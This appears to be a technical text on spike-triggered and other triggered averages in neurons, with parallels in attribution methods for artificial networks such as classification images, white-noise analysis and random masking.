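$$\text{STA}(s) = \frac{\theta}{A}\,f(s) + \sigma_0\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2B}}\;f'(s)$$

Here $f$ is the filter, $f'$ is its slope, $\sigma_0$ is the strength of the white noise, and $A$ and $B$ are the integrals of $f^2$ and $f'^2$. The higher the threshold, the more the filter dominates. Suppose the filter is $s\,e^{-s/10}$, which is zero at the time of the spike and peaks 10 milliseconds earlier. With a threshold of zero, the STA is positive for the last 10 milliseconds and negative before that, although the filter gives no input a negative weight. With a threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the STA is positive throughout but peaks at the time of the spike, where the filter is zero.

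At this high threshold, a simulated integrate-and-fire neuron had nearly the same STA. At a much lower threshold, the two STAs differed, probably because the spikes came closer together and the resets had more effect.

### The last moments before a spike

Paninski calculated the exact STA of an integrate-and-fire neuron without a leak. Such a neuron gives equal weight to all current since the last spike, so its filter is flat. Its average voltage a short time $s$ before a spike is nevertheless

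$$\bar u(s) \approx \theta - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8s}{\pi}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The voltage rises ever more steeply towards the threshold, and the average current grows as $1/\sqrt{s}$. It is about three times as high 0.1 milliseconds before the spike as 1 millisecond before.

The steep rise is a selection effect. With noisy input, a voltage very close to the threshold will probably cross it almost at once. So if the neuron fires now but did not fire a moment ago, its voltage was probably still some way below the threshold then, and the most recent current had to raise it the rest of the way.

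Close enough to the spike, the result depends only on the strength of the noise, not on the mean current, the leak or the reset voltage. The calculation also holds for a wide range of other voltage dynamics. Two neurons with quite different filters would therefore have the same peak just before the spike, so we can learn almost nothing from the peak about what either neuron computes.

The STA's width also depends on the injected noise, so it isn't a property of the neuron. When Paninski simulated the model in discrete time, the width shrank in proportion to the time step. With ideal white noise, it would shrink to zero as the time step did, rather than settle near the membrane's time constant as one might expect. The width does settle if the current first passes through a fixed filter that removes its fastest fluctuations. An experimenter who sees a very brief STA should therefore check how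 fast the injected noise fluctuated before concluding that the cell has a short memory.

### Why the average changes when the neuron does not

Stronger noise usually makes an integrate-and-fire neuron reach its threshold sooner, so resets cut off the filter earlier. For a rough estimate, suppose the intervals between spikes are exponentially distributed with mean $m$. The chance that no spike occurred in the last $s$ milliseconds is then $e^{-s/m}$, and the average weight of current from that time is proportional to

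$$e^{-s/\tau}\,e^{-s/m}$$

If the neuron's true time constant $\tau$ is 10 milliseconds, the apparent time constant is 9 milliseconds when the mean interval between spikes is 90 milliseconds, and 5 milliseconds when the mean interval is 10 milliseconds. Stronger noise shortens the mean interval, so the neuron appears to have adapted to the noise even though its leak and threshold are the same.

Famulare and Fairhall (2011) analysed this effect in *Adaptive probabilistic neural coding from deterministic spiking neurons*. The tail of the STA decayed with the membrane's time constant only when the noise was very weak, and faster otherwise. They also compared how well linear-nonlinear models predicted spikes using the STA or the true membrane filter. The true filter did better when the standard deviation of the noise was below about 0.6 times the distance from rest to threshold, and the STA did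 better above that. A linear-nonlinear model has no resets, and a shorter filter partly compensates for their absence. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the neuron applies a given filter.

Real cells show similar changes. In *Noise-driven adaptation*, Paninski, Lau and Reyes (2003) injected noisy current into neurons from the rat's sensorimotor cortex. As they increased the noise, the STA became narrower and its peak moved closer to the spike. The cells also became less sensitive to a given change in filtered current, and an integrate-and-fire model with fixed parameters reproduced this qualitatively. Because the current went directly into the cell body, changes in the synapses can't explain the result, but changes in the cell's own ion channels might have contributed.

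Pillow and Simoncelli applied their method to a monkey retinal ganglion cell recorded at 32 and 64 per cent contrast. The two STAs differed considerably, but the recovered filters were similar. However, the estimated time constants of the cell's leak were 19.1 and 6.5 milliseconds, a threefold difference that remained even after allowing for resets.

A fixed neuron can appear to adapt for reasons other than resets. In *Feature selection in simple neurons*, Famulare and Fairhall (2009) studied two models in which the voltage helps to drive the spike once it is high enough. In one, the STA changed with the noise mainly because of spiking and the reset. In the other, it changed mainly because stronger noise pushed the voltage into ranges where the cell responds differently. Selecting isolated spikes would remove only the first effect.

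### Systems that read their own output

The same difficulty arises wherever an output affects later outputs. Randomising the outside input doesn't help, because the system's own history still varies with that input. A language model, for example, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An average of the input before a chosen word therefore includes text that the model produced.

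Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much each token contributed to a model's next token while it answered 120 questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the total and the question 25 per cent. The question also influenced those earlier tokens, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these shares that it mattered less. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy and recommends stating which tokens an analysis holds fixed.

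In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) include the indirect influence by tracing contributions back through the generated tokens to the prompt. This improved their measures of attribution quality by up to 40 per cent on average. But the method sets negative contributions to zero, so it would miss a case like the counting unit, where an input helps by one route and hinders by another.

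Isolated outputs can hardly be selected in a language model, because its tokens follow one another without a gap and each stays in the input without erasing what came before. But a researcher can rewrite the model's earlier output, which is impossible with a neuron's past spikes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with models that had to keep a running sum over many turns. An average over what preceded the models' errors would probably show earlier errors, but perhaps only because some sequences were harder than others. The researchers therefore replaced the models' past answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so earlier errors caused later ones. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not affected.

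## Averages of synaptic inputs before a spike

In most of the examples so far, the averaged input was a stimulus or a current that an experimenter injected. In a working brain, a neuron's direct input comes through its synapses. An excitatory synapse briefly opens one kind of channel in the membrane, and an inhibitory synapse opens another. The conductance of each kind, in nanosiemens (nS), measures how easily current flows through it. The total synaptic current also depends on the voltage:

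$$I_{\text{syn}} = G_e\,(E_e - V) + G_i\,(E_i - V)$$

$G_e$ and $G_i$ are the total excitatory and inhibitory conductances, $V$ is the voltage, and $E_e$ and $E_i$ are the reversal potentials, the voltages at which the current through each kind of channel changes direction. If $E_e$ is 0 millivolts (mV) and $E_i$ is −80 mV, then at a voltage of −60 mV each nS of excitation adds 60 picoamperes (pA) of current and each nS of inhibition subtracts 20 pA.

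In a simulated neuron, one can record the conductance of every synapse and average the values that preceded spikes, so the average has only sampling error. An experimenter recording from a real neuron measures the voltage with an electrode in the cell body and has to infer the conductances from it.

### Estimating the conductances

A single voltage measurement gives one equation with two unknowns. In *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision*, Baudot, Levy and colleagues (2013) obtained more equations by repeatedly showing anaesthetised cats the same film while injecting different steady currents into a cell in the visual cortex.

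For example, suppose the membrane's leak conductance is 10 nS, with a reversal potential of −80 mV. At one moment in the film, the voltage is steady at −60 mV with no injected current and at −70 mV when the experimenter injects −400 pA. Since −400 pA shifts the voltage by −10 mV, the total conductance is 40 nS, of which the synapses provide 30 nS. The voltage without injected current is a quarter of the way from −80 to 0 mV, so a quarter of the total conductance, 10 nS, is excitatory, and the remaining 20 nS of synaptic conductance is inhibitory. When the voltage is changing, the calculation also includes the current that charges the membrane.

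An experimenter can inject only one current at a time, so the voltages for different currents come from different showings of the film. The estimated conductances therefore describe the input that the film evokes on average. If a chance burst of excitation fires the cell in only one showing, an average of these conductances before spikes will largely miss it. The calculation also treats the cell as a single compartment, although inputs on distant branches weaken before they reach the electrode.

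Another error comes from assuming a fixed reversal potential for inhibition. In mice, *Active cortical networks promote shunting fast synaptic inhibition in vivo* reports a higher value in the awake cortex than under anaesthesia. If the true value is −70 mV and the analysis assumes −80 mV, a drop of 8 nS in inhibition appears as a drop of 7 nS in inhibition and 1 nS in excitation. If the true value is −80 mV and the analysis assumes −70 mV, a drop of 7 nS in inhibition appears as a drop of 8 nS and a false rise of 1 nS in excitation. A small rise in excitation alongside a large drop in inhibition is therefore weak evidence that excitation changed.

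Pospischil, Piwkowska and colleagues (2007), in *Calculating event-triggered average synaptic conductances from the membrane potential*, developed a method that needs only one voltage recording and can use the input before each individual spike. *Characterizing synaptic conductance fluctuations in cortical neurons* (2007) describes the steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of each conductance from the recording.
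2. Divide time into short steps. At each step, many combinations of excitation and inhibition would produce the next voltage.
3. Calculate how probable each combination is, given the two distributions, and take the average path through them. Because the distribution is symmetric, this is also the most probable path.
4. Line these paths up on the spikes and average them.

The method worked in a simulated integrate-and-fire neuron. It also worked in real cortical neurons into which the researchers had injected artificial conductances, so that they knew the right answer. But the division between excitation and inhibition depends heavily on the first step. Suppose the voltage is near −60 and the synaptic current is 240 pA above its usual level. A 4 nS rise in excitation would account for this, and so would a 12 nS drop in inhibition. If both conductances are Gaussian and excitation has a standard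 deviation of 3 nS, the most probable changes are:

| Standard deviation of inhibition | Correlation between the two | Change in excitation | Change in inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 nS | 0 | +2.0 nS | −6.0 nS |
| 18 nS | 0 | +0.8 nS | −9.6 nS |
| 18 nS | 0.8 | −1.3 nS | −16.0 nS |

In the last row, excitation is below its mean even though the cell is receiving extra current, because excitation and inhibition usually fall together and the drop in inhibition has the larger effect. Wrongly treating them as independent would give the values in the second row, with the wrong sign for excitation. This error is plausible because *Characterizing synaptic conductance fluctuations in cortical neurons* notes that the two can be substantially correlated during responses to sensory stimuli.

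The table also gives the true average conductances at moments when the current is this high. In the second row, reduced inhibition accounts for 192 of the 240 pA, or 80 per cent. So if a neuron is under heavy, strongly fluctuating inhibition, its spikes should mostly follow drops in inhibition, with only a small rise in excitation.

### Excitation and inhibition before spikes in the visual cortex

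Baudot and colleagues estimated conductances in six cells. Three were simple cells, which respond to light and dark in separate parts of the image. When the cat was shown a photograph that moved as if the animal were looking around, excitation in these three cells rose before spikes and inhibition dipped at almost the same time. The dip had a half-width of about 60 milliseconds for the photograph and 15 to 20 for random noise. With steadily drifting stripes, excitation and inhibition alternated, so excitation was largely unopposed for several hundred milliseconds in each cycle.

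The researchers call the brief change in balance a "spiking opportunity window". It would explain why the cells fired rarely but at precise times during the moving photograph. In the simple cells, overall inhibition during the stimuli was 30 to 100 per cent above its resting level, so the dips were short interruptions of strong inhibition.

In one complex cell, by contrast, inhibition rose together with excitation before spikes, but peaked about 6 milliseconds after it and lasted longer. The correlation between the two conductances was 0.68 for the moving photograph. As in the earlier example of two correlated inputs, inhibition appears to help fire this cell only because the same events in the film evoke both conductances. If the conductances were equally variable and had the driving forces used above (60 and 20 millivolts), inhibition would be above its mean before spikes whenever the correlation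 exceeded one third.

It is hard to know how common either pattern is from so few cells, and nobody prevented the dip in inhibition to see which spikes would disappear.

An input can also be closely related to a neuron's voltage but only weakly related to its spikes. In rodents, the voltages of neighbouring cortical neurons rise and fall together, yet when one fires, the other's average voltage hardly rises beforehand. Yim, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of correlated inputs to neurons*, point out that this is hard to explain if the neurons simply share a large part of their input. In a standard model with an input correlation of 0.72, the neighbour's average voltage rose clearly before the spike. They suggest that the neurons share a background input that rarely makes them fire, and that each fires in response to its own occasional volleys of synchronous excitation.

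### Averaging the currents inside a cell

Besides its synaptic channels, a neuron has many channels that open and close depending on its voltage. In *Hyperpolarization-Activated Cation Channels Shape the Spiking Frequency Preference*, Inibhunu, Moradi Chameh and colleagues (2023) averaged the currents through these channels in a detailed model of a human layer 5 cortical neuron. They focused mainly on the h-current, which flows inwards through channels that open when the voltage is low.

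The model has ten ionic currents and a passive leak. The researchers injected 30 2.5-second samples of noise and adjusted the mean current so that the model fired about 12 to 15 times per sample. At each instant they calculated each current's percentage of the total inward or outward current. They then averaged these percentages over the 30, 100 and 200 milliseconds before a spike, using only spikes with no other spike in the window.

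In the 200-millisecond window, the h-current's share of the inward current rose, then fell towards zero as the spike approached. It fell for 63 per cent of the window, compared with 56 per cent when the h-conductance was doubled and 70 per cent when it was halved. The main outward currents mostly changed in one direction. For example, one potassium current's share rose for 95 per cent of the window.

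Shares are harder to interpret than amounts because they add up to 100 per cent. The h-current and one sodium current made up nearly all of the inward current, so whenever one share rose, the other had to fall. If the h-current stayed constant while the sodium current grew, the h-current's share would still fall. Inibhunu and colleagues attribute most of the change before the spike to the h-current, because the sodium current acts mainly during the spike, but the percentages alone are not enough to confirm this.

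The three windows also average different sets of spikes, because at this firing rate only about a third of spikes would follow 200 milliseconds of silence if they came at random. Part of the longest average may reflect the silence instead of the approach to the spike, as in the integrate-and-fire simulations of isolated spikes. The voltage may stay low for longer during a silence, which would itself open more h-channels.

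The evidence that the h-current affects firing comes from removing it. The human model normally follows slow rhythms in its input especially well, with a peak at about 3 cycles per second, and this peak disappeared when the researchers removed the h-current. In a rodent model, the h-current had a much smaller share before spikes, and removing it did not change which rhythms the model followed.

During one stretch of noise, the human model fired with the normal h-conductance and with none, but not with half or double the normal amount. Increasing the h-current therefore did not consistently add or remove spikes. The h-current's average share of the inward current can't predict an effect like this.

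### How synchrony changes firing

Correlation between inputs distorts their individual averages, but it also changes how often the neuron fires. Salinas and Sejnowski (2000), in *Impact of Correlated Synaptic Input on Output Firing Rate and Variability*, calculated this effect. For $M$ excitatory and $M$ inhibitory inputs of equal size, all firing at rate $r$, the variance of the net input in a short time step $\Delta t$ is

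$$\sigma^2 = r\,\Delta t\,M\,\big[\,2 + M(\rho_{EE} + \rho_{II} - 2\rho_{EI})\,\big]$$

The three $\rho$ terms are the correlations between pairs of excitatory inputs, pairs of inhibitory inputs, and mixed pairs. They don't change the mean input, but their effect on the variance grows with the square of the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, a correlation of only 0.002 between excitatory inputs doubles the variance. Correlation between excitation and inhibition reduces the variance, because the two cancel when they arrive together.

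The effect of correlation between inputs depends on what makes the neuron fire. If excitation exceeds inhibition by a wide margin, the mean input carries the voltage to threshold. If the two balance, only fluctuations in the input can carry it there. Salinas and Sejnowski simulated a balanced neuron with 160 excitatory and 40 inhibitory inputs. When pairs of excitatory inputs shared 10 per cent of the random drive that made them fire, the neuron's firing rate rose by about 60 per cent, and when they shared about 15 per cent, the rate doubled. When all the inputs, excitatory and inhibitory, shared 10 per cent, the increase almost vanished. In an unbalanced neuron, correlation had a smaller effect, mostly near the threshold.

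The relative timing of excitation and inhibition also affects how often a neuron fires. In another simulation, the input rates rose and fell 40 times a second. When the inhibitory rhythm was shifted by 6.25 milliseconds relative to the excitatory one, the neuron fired almost twice as often as with uncorrelated inputs, because excitation peaked while inhibition was weaker.

Yim and colleagues found that as they increased the correlation between inputs, the output rate first rose and then fell. A synchronous volley much larger than necessary still usually fires the neuron only once, so the extra inputs add no spikes.

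Even weak correlations between synaptic inputs can substantially increase voltage fluctuations in cortical neurons. *Opposing Effects of Intrinsic Conductance and Correlated Synaptic Input on Vm-Fluctuations* reports that independent inputs to a model neuron produced fluctuations of at most 1.3 millivolts, much smaller than those in real recordings. Correlations of about 0.003 between 1,770 excitatory inputs and 0.017 between 299 inhibitory ones raised this to a realistic 3.2 millivolts. *Subthreshold variability of neuronal populations driven by synchronous synaptic inputs* gives 0.01 to 0.04 as the physiological range for input correlations.

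At the low end of that range, an individual synapse's average depends little on the synapse's own weight. With 1,000 equally strong excitatory inputs and a correlation of 0.01 between every pair, each input's average is about 11 times what its own weight would produce, because each of the other 999 adds a little to it. An input with the same correlations but no effect on the neuron would still have an average about 91 per cent as large as the others'.

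### A model neuron with 270 synapses

In the mouse cortex, a neuron's strongest synapses tend to come from neurons that respond to the same things it does, so these inputs are often active together. If they have large averages before spikes, either their strength or their synchrony could be responsible. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike output* (Buchholz, Gastone Guilabert and colleagues, 2023) separated the two effects in a simulated layer 2/3 cortical neuron.

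The researchers first measured 74 connections in slices of mouse brain. A single input raised the voltage by 0.29 to 4.15 millivolts, with a mean of 1.23. The ten connections that raised it by more than 2 millivolts all weakened when activated twice in quick succession.

The model is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 270 excitatory inputs and a threshold 20 millivolts above rest, so even the largest inputs can't make it spike alone. Thirty-five of the inputs are strong. They fire often and nearly in synchrony, and they weaken with use. The other 235 are weak and fire about 1.2 spikes per second on average, with little synchrony.

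Buchholz and colleagues smoothed each input's spike train and the neuron's own over about 10 milliseconds, then calculated the correlation between the two. Like a triggered average, the correlation measures how much an input's activity around output spikes differs from its usual activity, but it is also divided by how much the input varies. Because of the smoothing, it counts some input spikes that arrive just after the output spike and can't have caused it.

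They then changed the model in several ways:

| Model | Output (spikes per second) | Mean correlation of the 35 synchronous inputs with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.7 | 0.15 |
| 235 weak inputs removed | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 35 strong inputs removed | almost none | – |
| Strengths shuffled among all inputs | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| No weakening or strengthening with use | 18.0 | 0.21 |

In the unchanged model, the weak inputs had a mean correlation of only 0.02 with the output. After the shuffle, the 35 synchronous inputs were no stronger on average than the rest, but their correlation with the output was still four times as high. Buchholz and colleagues conclude that synchrony and high firing rates mainly determine which inputs drive the neuron. Giving those inputs the strongest synapses roughly doubles their correlation with the output and makes the neuron respond more readily.

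The shuffle rules out strength as the main reason for the difference between the two groups, but it doesn't separate the effects of synchrony and firing rate, because the 35 inputs kept both. The model also has no inhibitory synapses, which Salinas and Sejnowski found can cancel much of the effect of synchronous excitation.

The weak inputs matter more than their individual correlations suggest. Removing all of them reduced the output by 95 per cent. When the researchers replaced them with a steady rise in voltage, the strong inputs regained their usual correlation with the output. Much of the weak inputs' contribution is therefore to bring the neuron closer to threshold. Removing the weak inputs changed the strong inputs' correlations only when the strong synapses weakened with use.

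Removing either the strong inputs or the weak inputs eliminated nearly all the neuron's spikes. If each group were credited with the fraction of spikes lost without it, the two shares would add up to almost 200 per cent.

### Dividing the credit for a spike

A smaller example makes it easier to see why the shares don't add up. Let a unit have three equally strong inputs, A, B and C, and let it fire only when all three arrive together. In one time bin they do, and it fires. Here are some ways to divide the credit:

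- **By removal.** Without A there would have been no spike, and the same is true of B and C. Each gets 100 per cent, or 300 per cent in total.
- **By order.** Add the inputs one at a time. The first two achieve nothing and the third fires the unit, so it gets all the credit. But the inputs arrived together, so the order is arbitrary.
- **By averaging over orders.** Each input comes third in a third of all possible orders, so each gets one third. Game theorists call this the Shapley value.

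None of these is factually mistaken. All are based on the same facts about which inputs arrived, how strong they were, what the threshold was, and what would have happened in every other case. More data would not settle which division is right, because we already know everything about the unit. In the earlier problem of two perfectly correlated inputs, by contrast, the recording couldn't reveal the weights, but an intervention could have.

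A triggered average divides the credit in another way, which depends on how often each input is active. Suppose the three inputs are independent, with A active in 90 per cent of bins, B in 50 per cent and C in 1 per cent.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in | 90% of bins | 50% of bins | 1% of bins |
| Triggered average | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Increase in the chance of a spike when switched on | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.45 |
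| Spikes lost if removed | all | all | all |

The unit responds identically to its inputs, yet C's average is ten times A's. All three are always active at a spike, but C is active least often overall. The average is therefore useful for predicting when the unit will fire. C is also the best input to switch on to get more spikes, because A and B are often already active. But removing any of the three is equally effective at preventing spikes.

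Removal gives the opposite result when more inputs arrive than the unit needs. If five equally strong inputs arrive together and the threshold is still three, removing any one of them leaves the spike in place, so each gets zero credit. Yet the inputs caused the spike, and any of the ten possible groups of three would have been enough. Averaging over the orders in which the inputs could be added gives each one fifth of the credit.

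The choice of how to divide credit still matters when inputs have unequal strengths. Suppose A, B and C raise the voltage by 5, 3 and 2 units, which are 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the total. If the threshold is 10, the unit needs all three to fire, so removal and averaging over orders both give them equal credit. If the threshold falls to 7, A can fire the unit with either B or C. Only removing A now prevents the spike, and averaging over orders gives A two thirds of the credit and the others one sixth each, although their shares of the voltage haven't changed.

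In real neurons, the spike threshold varies. Platkiewicz and Brette (2011), in *Impact of Fast Sodium Channel Inactivation on Spike Threshold Dynamics*, explain that a slow rise in voltage gives some of the sodium channels that start a spike time to shut down, which raises the threshold. A fast rise gives them less time. The threshold is therefore lower when inputs arrive together than when the same inputs are spread over a longer period. How much one input contributes depends on the timing of the others, however credit is divided among them.

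Synchrony is a property of the group, not of any single input. If an experimenter shifted each input's spikes slightly and independently, every input would keep its strength and firing rate, but the unit that needs three inputs at once would rarely fire. A synchronous group can have the same effect on the voltage as one larger input. *Exact analysis of the subthreshold variability for conductance-based neuronal models* gives the example of ten synapses that always fire together, which have the same effect as one synapse ten times as strong.

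It is therefore often better to consider the synchronous inputs as a group. We can ask how many spikes the unit would lose if those inputs were removed or spread out in time, which has a definite answer and doesn't require dividing credit among them. Stimulating the inputs one at a time could miss the effect altogether, because no single input produces a spike in an otherwise silent unit with a threshold of three.

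## Triggered averages over the inputs of artificial networks

To apply the method to an artificial network, researchers feed it random noise, group the noise samples by the network's answer, and average each group. The answer takes the place of the spike. A classifier for handwritten digits yields ten averages, one per digit, and each should show what in the noise moved the network towards that answer. Such a classifier processes each image independently, so its earlier answers can't distort the averages as a neuron's earlier spikes do.

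### Classification images

Researchers who study perception used the same procedure on people first. In a typical experiment, a person sees one of two pictures, or signals, buried in noise and says which one it was. The noise sometimes happens to resemble one of the signals and tips the decision. If $\mathbf{m}_{s,r}$ is the average noise over all trials with signal $s$ and response $r$, the classification image is

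$$\mathbf{c} = \sum_{s=1}^{2}\big(\mathbf{m}_{s,2}-\mathbf{m}_{s,1}\big)$$

The calculation subtracts the average noise that accompanied answer 1 from the average noise that accompanied answer 2. It excludes the signals because people usually answer correctly, so averaging the complete pictures would mostly reproduce the two signals, regardless of which parts of them the person had used.

*Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* traces the idea to hearing research by Ahumada and colleagues, although most later studies concerned vision. *Classification images* (Murray, 2011) reviews fifteen years of this work, including versions for more than two possible answers. *Reverse correlation* describes a study in which people sorted noisy pictures of faces by how likely each face was to be a manager's. The averaged noise showed what the participants expected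 a manager to look like, which need not resemble any real manager.

People tire long before the average is clear. When the images contained only noise, each participant typically had to complete thousands of trials, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*. Adding the noise to a blurred picture of a face reduced this to several hundred, but the resulting average can only be a variation on that face.

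### A million noise images

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) tested the method on several artificial networks. One was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it labelled 99.2 per cent of the test digits correctly. They then fed it a million white-noise images, each 28 by 28 pixels.

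The network labelled most of the noise as 8. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits. When Borji and Lin fed the averages back into the network, it labelled each one as the matching digit, except the average for 8, which it labelled 2.

They also used the averages as templates to classify test images. They multiplied each image by each average, pixel by pixel, added up the products, and chose the digit whose average gave the largest total. For comparison, they did the same with logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit. Guessing would get 10 per cent of the images right.

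| Templates | Real digits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Mean training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of logistic regression | 83.8% |

The noise averages from logistic regression did not look like digits, yet they made better templates than the averages that did. Looking right to a person is therefore weak evidence that an average captures more of what the classifier computes.

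Template accuracy isn't a good measure of that either. The mean training images scored higher than both sets of noise averages, even though they come from the labelled data without any network. A more direct test would be to use the averages to predict the network's outputs for new noise, as Chichilnisky predicted the spikes of retinal cells.

Borji and Lin intervened by mixing the averages into real digits. When the mixture was 80 per cent average and 20 per cent digit, the convolutional network gave the intended answer 21 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent when a mean training image replaced the average in the same proportion.

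Even for logistic regression, where each digit has a single filter, the noise average differs from the filter because the digits compete. With Gaussian white noise, the average for digit $k$ is

$$\text{average}_k \;\propto\; \sum_{j\neq k} b_{kj}\,(\mathbf{w}_k-\mathbf{w}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the filter for digit $k$, and $b_{kj}$ is larger the more noise falls near the boundary between $k$ and $j$. If a classifier labels most noise as 8, the average for 3 will mainly show what separates a 3 from an 8. It will contain little about what separates a 3 from a 5, which matters just as much for real digits.

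### Why the noise falls into a few classes

An uneven split also weakens the averages. If the network classifies 90 per cent of the noise as 8, the average for 8, measured against the overall mean, is exactly minus one ninth of the average for the remaining noise. This makes it a faint negative of the average for the other digits, which may be why the network didn't recognise it.

The average for a rare answer is noisy because few images go into it. Borji and Lin repeated the experiment with a clothing classifier, giving it a million images of more structured noise. It labelled 484,047 of them as bags and three as sandals, so the chance error in the sandal average is about 400 times as large as in the bag average.

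Borji and Lin suggest that 8 attracts noise because it shares so much structure with other digits. Another possible reason comes from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), which found that a network's output often drifts towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker activity in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on fixed terms that the network adds regardless of the input. A network in this state would give nearly all noise the same label, even if that label scored only slightly higher than the others. Kang and colleagues did not test this on noise averages, and their rule has exceptions. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) constructed random-looking images that networks classified with near-perfect scores.

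The problem was worse on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin fed a million structured noise images to pretrained networks. ResNet152 assigned no images to 564 of the classes, so those classes had no average. Two smaller networks gave every image the same label. ResNet152's averages, used as templates, labelled 0.18 per cent of real photographs correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. This was a harsh test, because the noise images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the networks had learned from images of 224 by 224. More noise images would sharpen the existing averages, but they would produce averages for the empty classes only if the network can assign noise of that kind to them.

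### Noise with structure

The structured noise was an attempt to get more from each image. Borji and Lin made it as follows:

1. Describe every training image as a weighted sum of small striped patches of different sizes and orientations (960 of them for the digits).
2. Find the main ways in which these weights vary together across the training images. For the digits, 250 combinations captured 96 per cent of the variation.
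3. Choose a random value for each combination, within the range found in real images, and build the picture it describes.

With this noise, the accuracy of the digit templates rose from 25.8 to 35.5 per cent, but accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, fell slightly, from 23.7 to 21.7 per cent. A third version used faint digit-like shapes from a partly trained image generator and needed about 100 images to produce a recognisable average, compared with about 10,000 for white noise.

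The gain on the digits is hard to interpret. Pixels in the structured noise are correlated as they are in real digits, so the average reflects those correlations as well as the network. Some of its resemblance to digits could therefore come from the noise. Computing the same average for a network with random weights would show how much.

### Recovering convolutional filters

The method works best on single units near the input. Borji and Lin fed a million random patterns to their networks and averaged the patterns, weighting each by the response of one unit. For first-layer units, the averages matched the filters the networks had learned, for both digits and colour photographs.

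A first-layer unit takes one weighted sum of a small patch, five by five pixels in the digit network, and passes it through a fixed function. It is therefore a linear-nonlinear model with one filter, and averaging over white noise recovers its weights. Anyone can check the result by reading the weights directly, so the average adds no new information. Averages for units in deeper layers showed edges and other structure, but these units combine many earlier ones, so there is no single filter to compare the averages with. For the photograph network, Borji and Lin had to replace the function that sets negative sums to zero because it left some units inactive, so the averages strictly describe the altered network.

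Noise can also reveal behaviour that ordinary images would not. Borji and Lin drew a small x in the top left corner of half the zeros in a training set and labelled those zeros as 1. The trained network was nearly perfect on clean digits, but it classified every zero with an x as 1. The noise averages had a strong spot where the x had been drawn. Averages of clean digits could not have shown this, because that corner is always empty in them.

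### The trade-off between noise and natural inputs

Using noise removes the correlation between inputs, but the network never receives such inputs in use, while natural inputs are realistic but correlated. Choosing one over the other can change which input seems to matter.

Suppose a unit has two Gaussian inputs, each with variance 1, that are almost equal in natural data, with a correlation of 0.99. If the inputs differ by less than 0.5, the unit fires when the first exceeds 1. If they differ by more, it fires when the second exceeds 1. The first rule then applies to 99.96 per cent of natural inputs but only 28 per cent of white noise.

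| Inputs | Average of first input | Average of second input |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.02 | 1.51 |
| Natural | 1.53 | 1.51 |
| Natural, whitened | about 1.5 | about 0 |

The noise average precisely estimates a rule that the unit rarely uses. The natural average can't separate the effects of the two inputs. Whitening gives the right answer for natural inputs, but at this correlation it multiplies the error variance by 50. It may also fail on real images and texts, which are neither Gaussian nor limited to two values.

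*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) reports a change of this kind in an artificial network of spiking units. On ordinary photographs, a unit's chance of firing rose in a regular way with the number of correlated units in the previous layer that fired together. Random noise in the photographs disrupted this relationship, especially in the early and middle layers, although the weights stayed the same.

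The same choice arises when we ask what a network would do without a particular input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways to define the output in that case. One replaces the missing input with a value from outside and keeps the others, which can create combinations that never occur. The other averages over natural cases in which the remaining inputs have their observed values, but an input that the network ignores can then receive credit because it helps to predict one that the network uses. The two definitions agree only if the inputs are independent.

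### Random masks

A compromise is to start from a real image and hide random parts of it. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Make a grid of seven by seven cells and switch each cell on or off at random.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, smooth its edges and shift it by a random amount.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, so that the parts that are off turn black.
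4. Record the network's score for the chosen class.
5. Repeat this 4,000 to 8,000 times, and average the masks, weighting each by its score.

With $M_i$ for the mask's value at pixel $i$ and $f$ for the score, the importance of the pixel is

$$S_i = \frac{E[f\,M_i]}{E[M_i]}$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that for masks that are either on or off, this is $S_i$, the mean score when pixel $i$ is visible. It is also another form of triggered average, because the score-weighted average mask minus the overall average mask equals $E[M_i]\,(S_i/E[f]-1)$ at pixel $i$. If every pixel is visible equally often, both versions rank the pixels in the same order.

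In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a network shown a photograph of several sheep also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They also applied the method to a captioning model and got a separate map of the image for each word.

Because the cells are switched on and off independently, a cell can't gain importance just because its contents usually appear beside something else. The meadow behind a cow is marked as important only if hiding it lowers the network's cow score for that picture. The result applies only to that picture and doesn't show which features the network generally uses to recognise cows. The map is also coarse because neighbouring pixels share a cell and are hidden together, which blurs it just as correlated pixels blur a spike-triggered average. Petsiuk and colleagues accepted this because masking 50,176 pixels individually would require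 far more samples, and scattered black pixels can change a network's answer for reasons unrelated to the picture.

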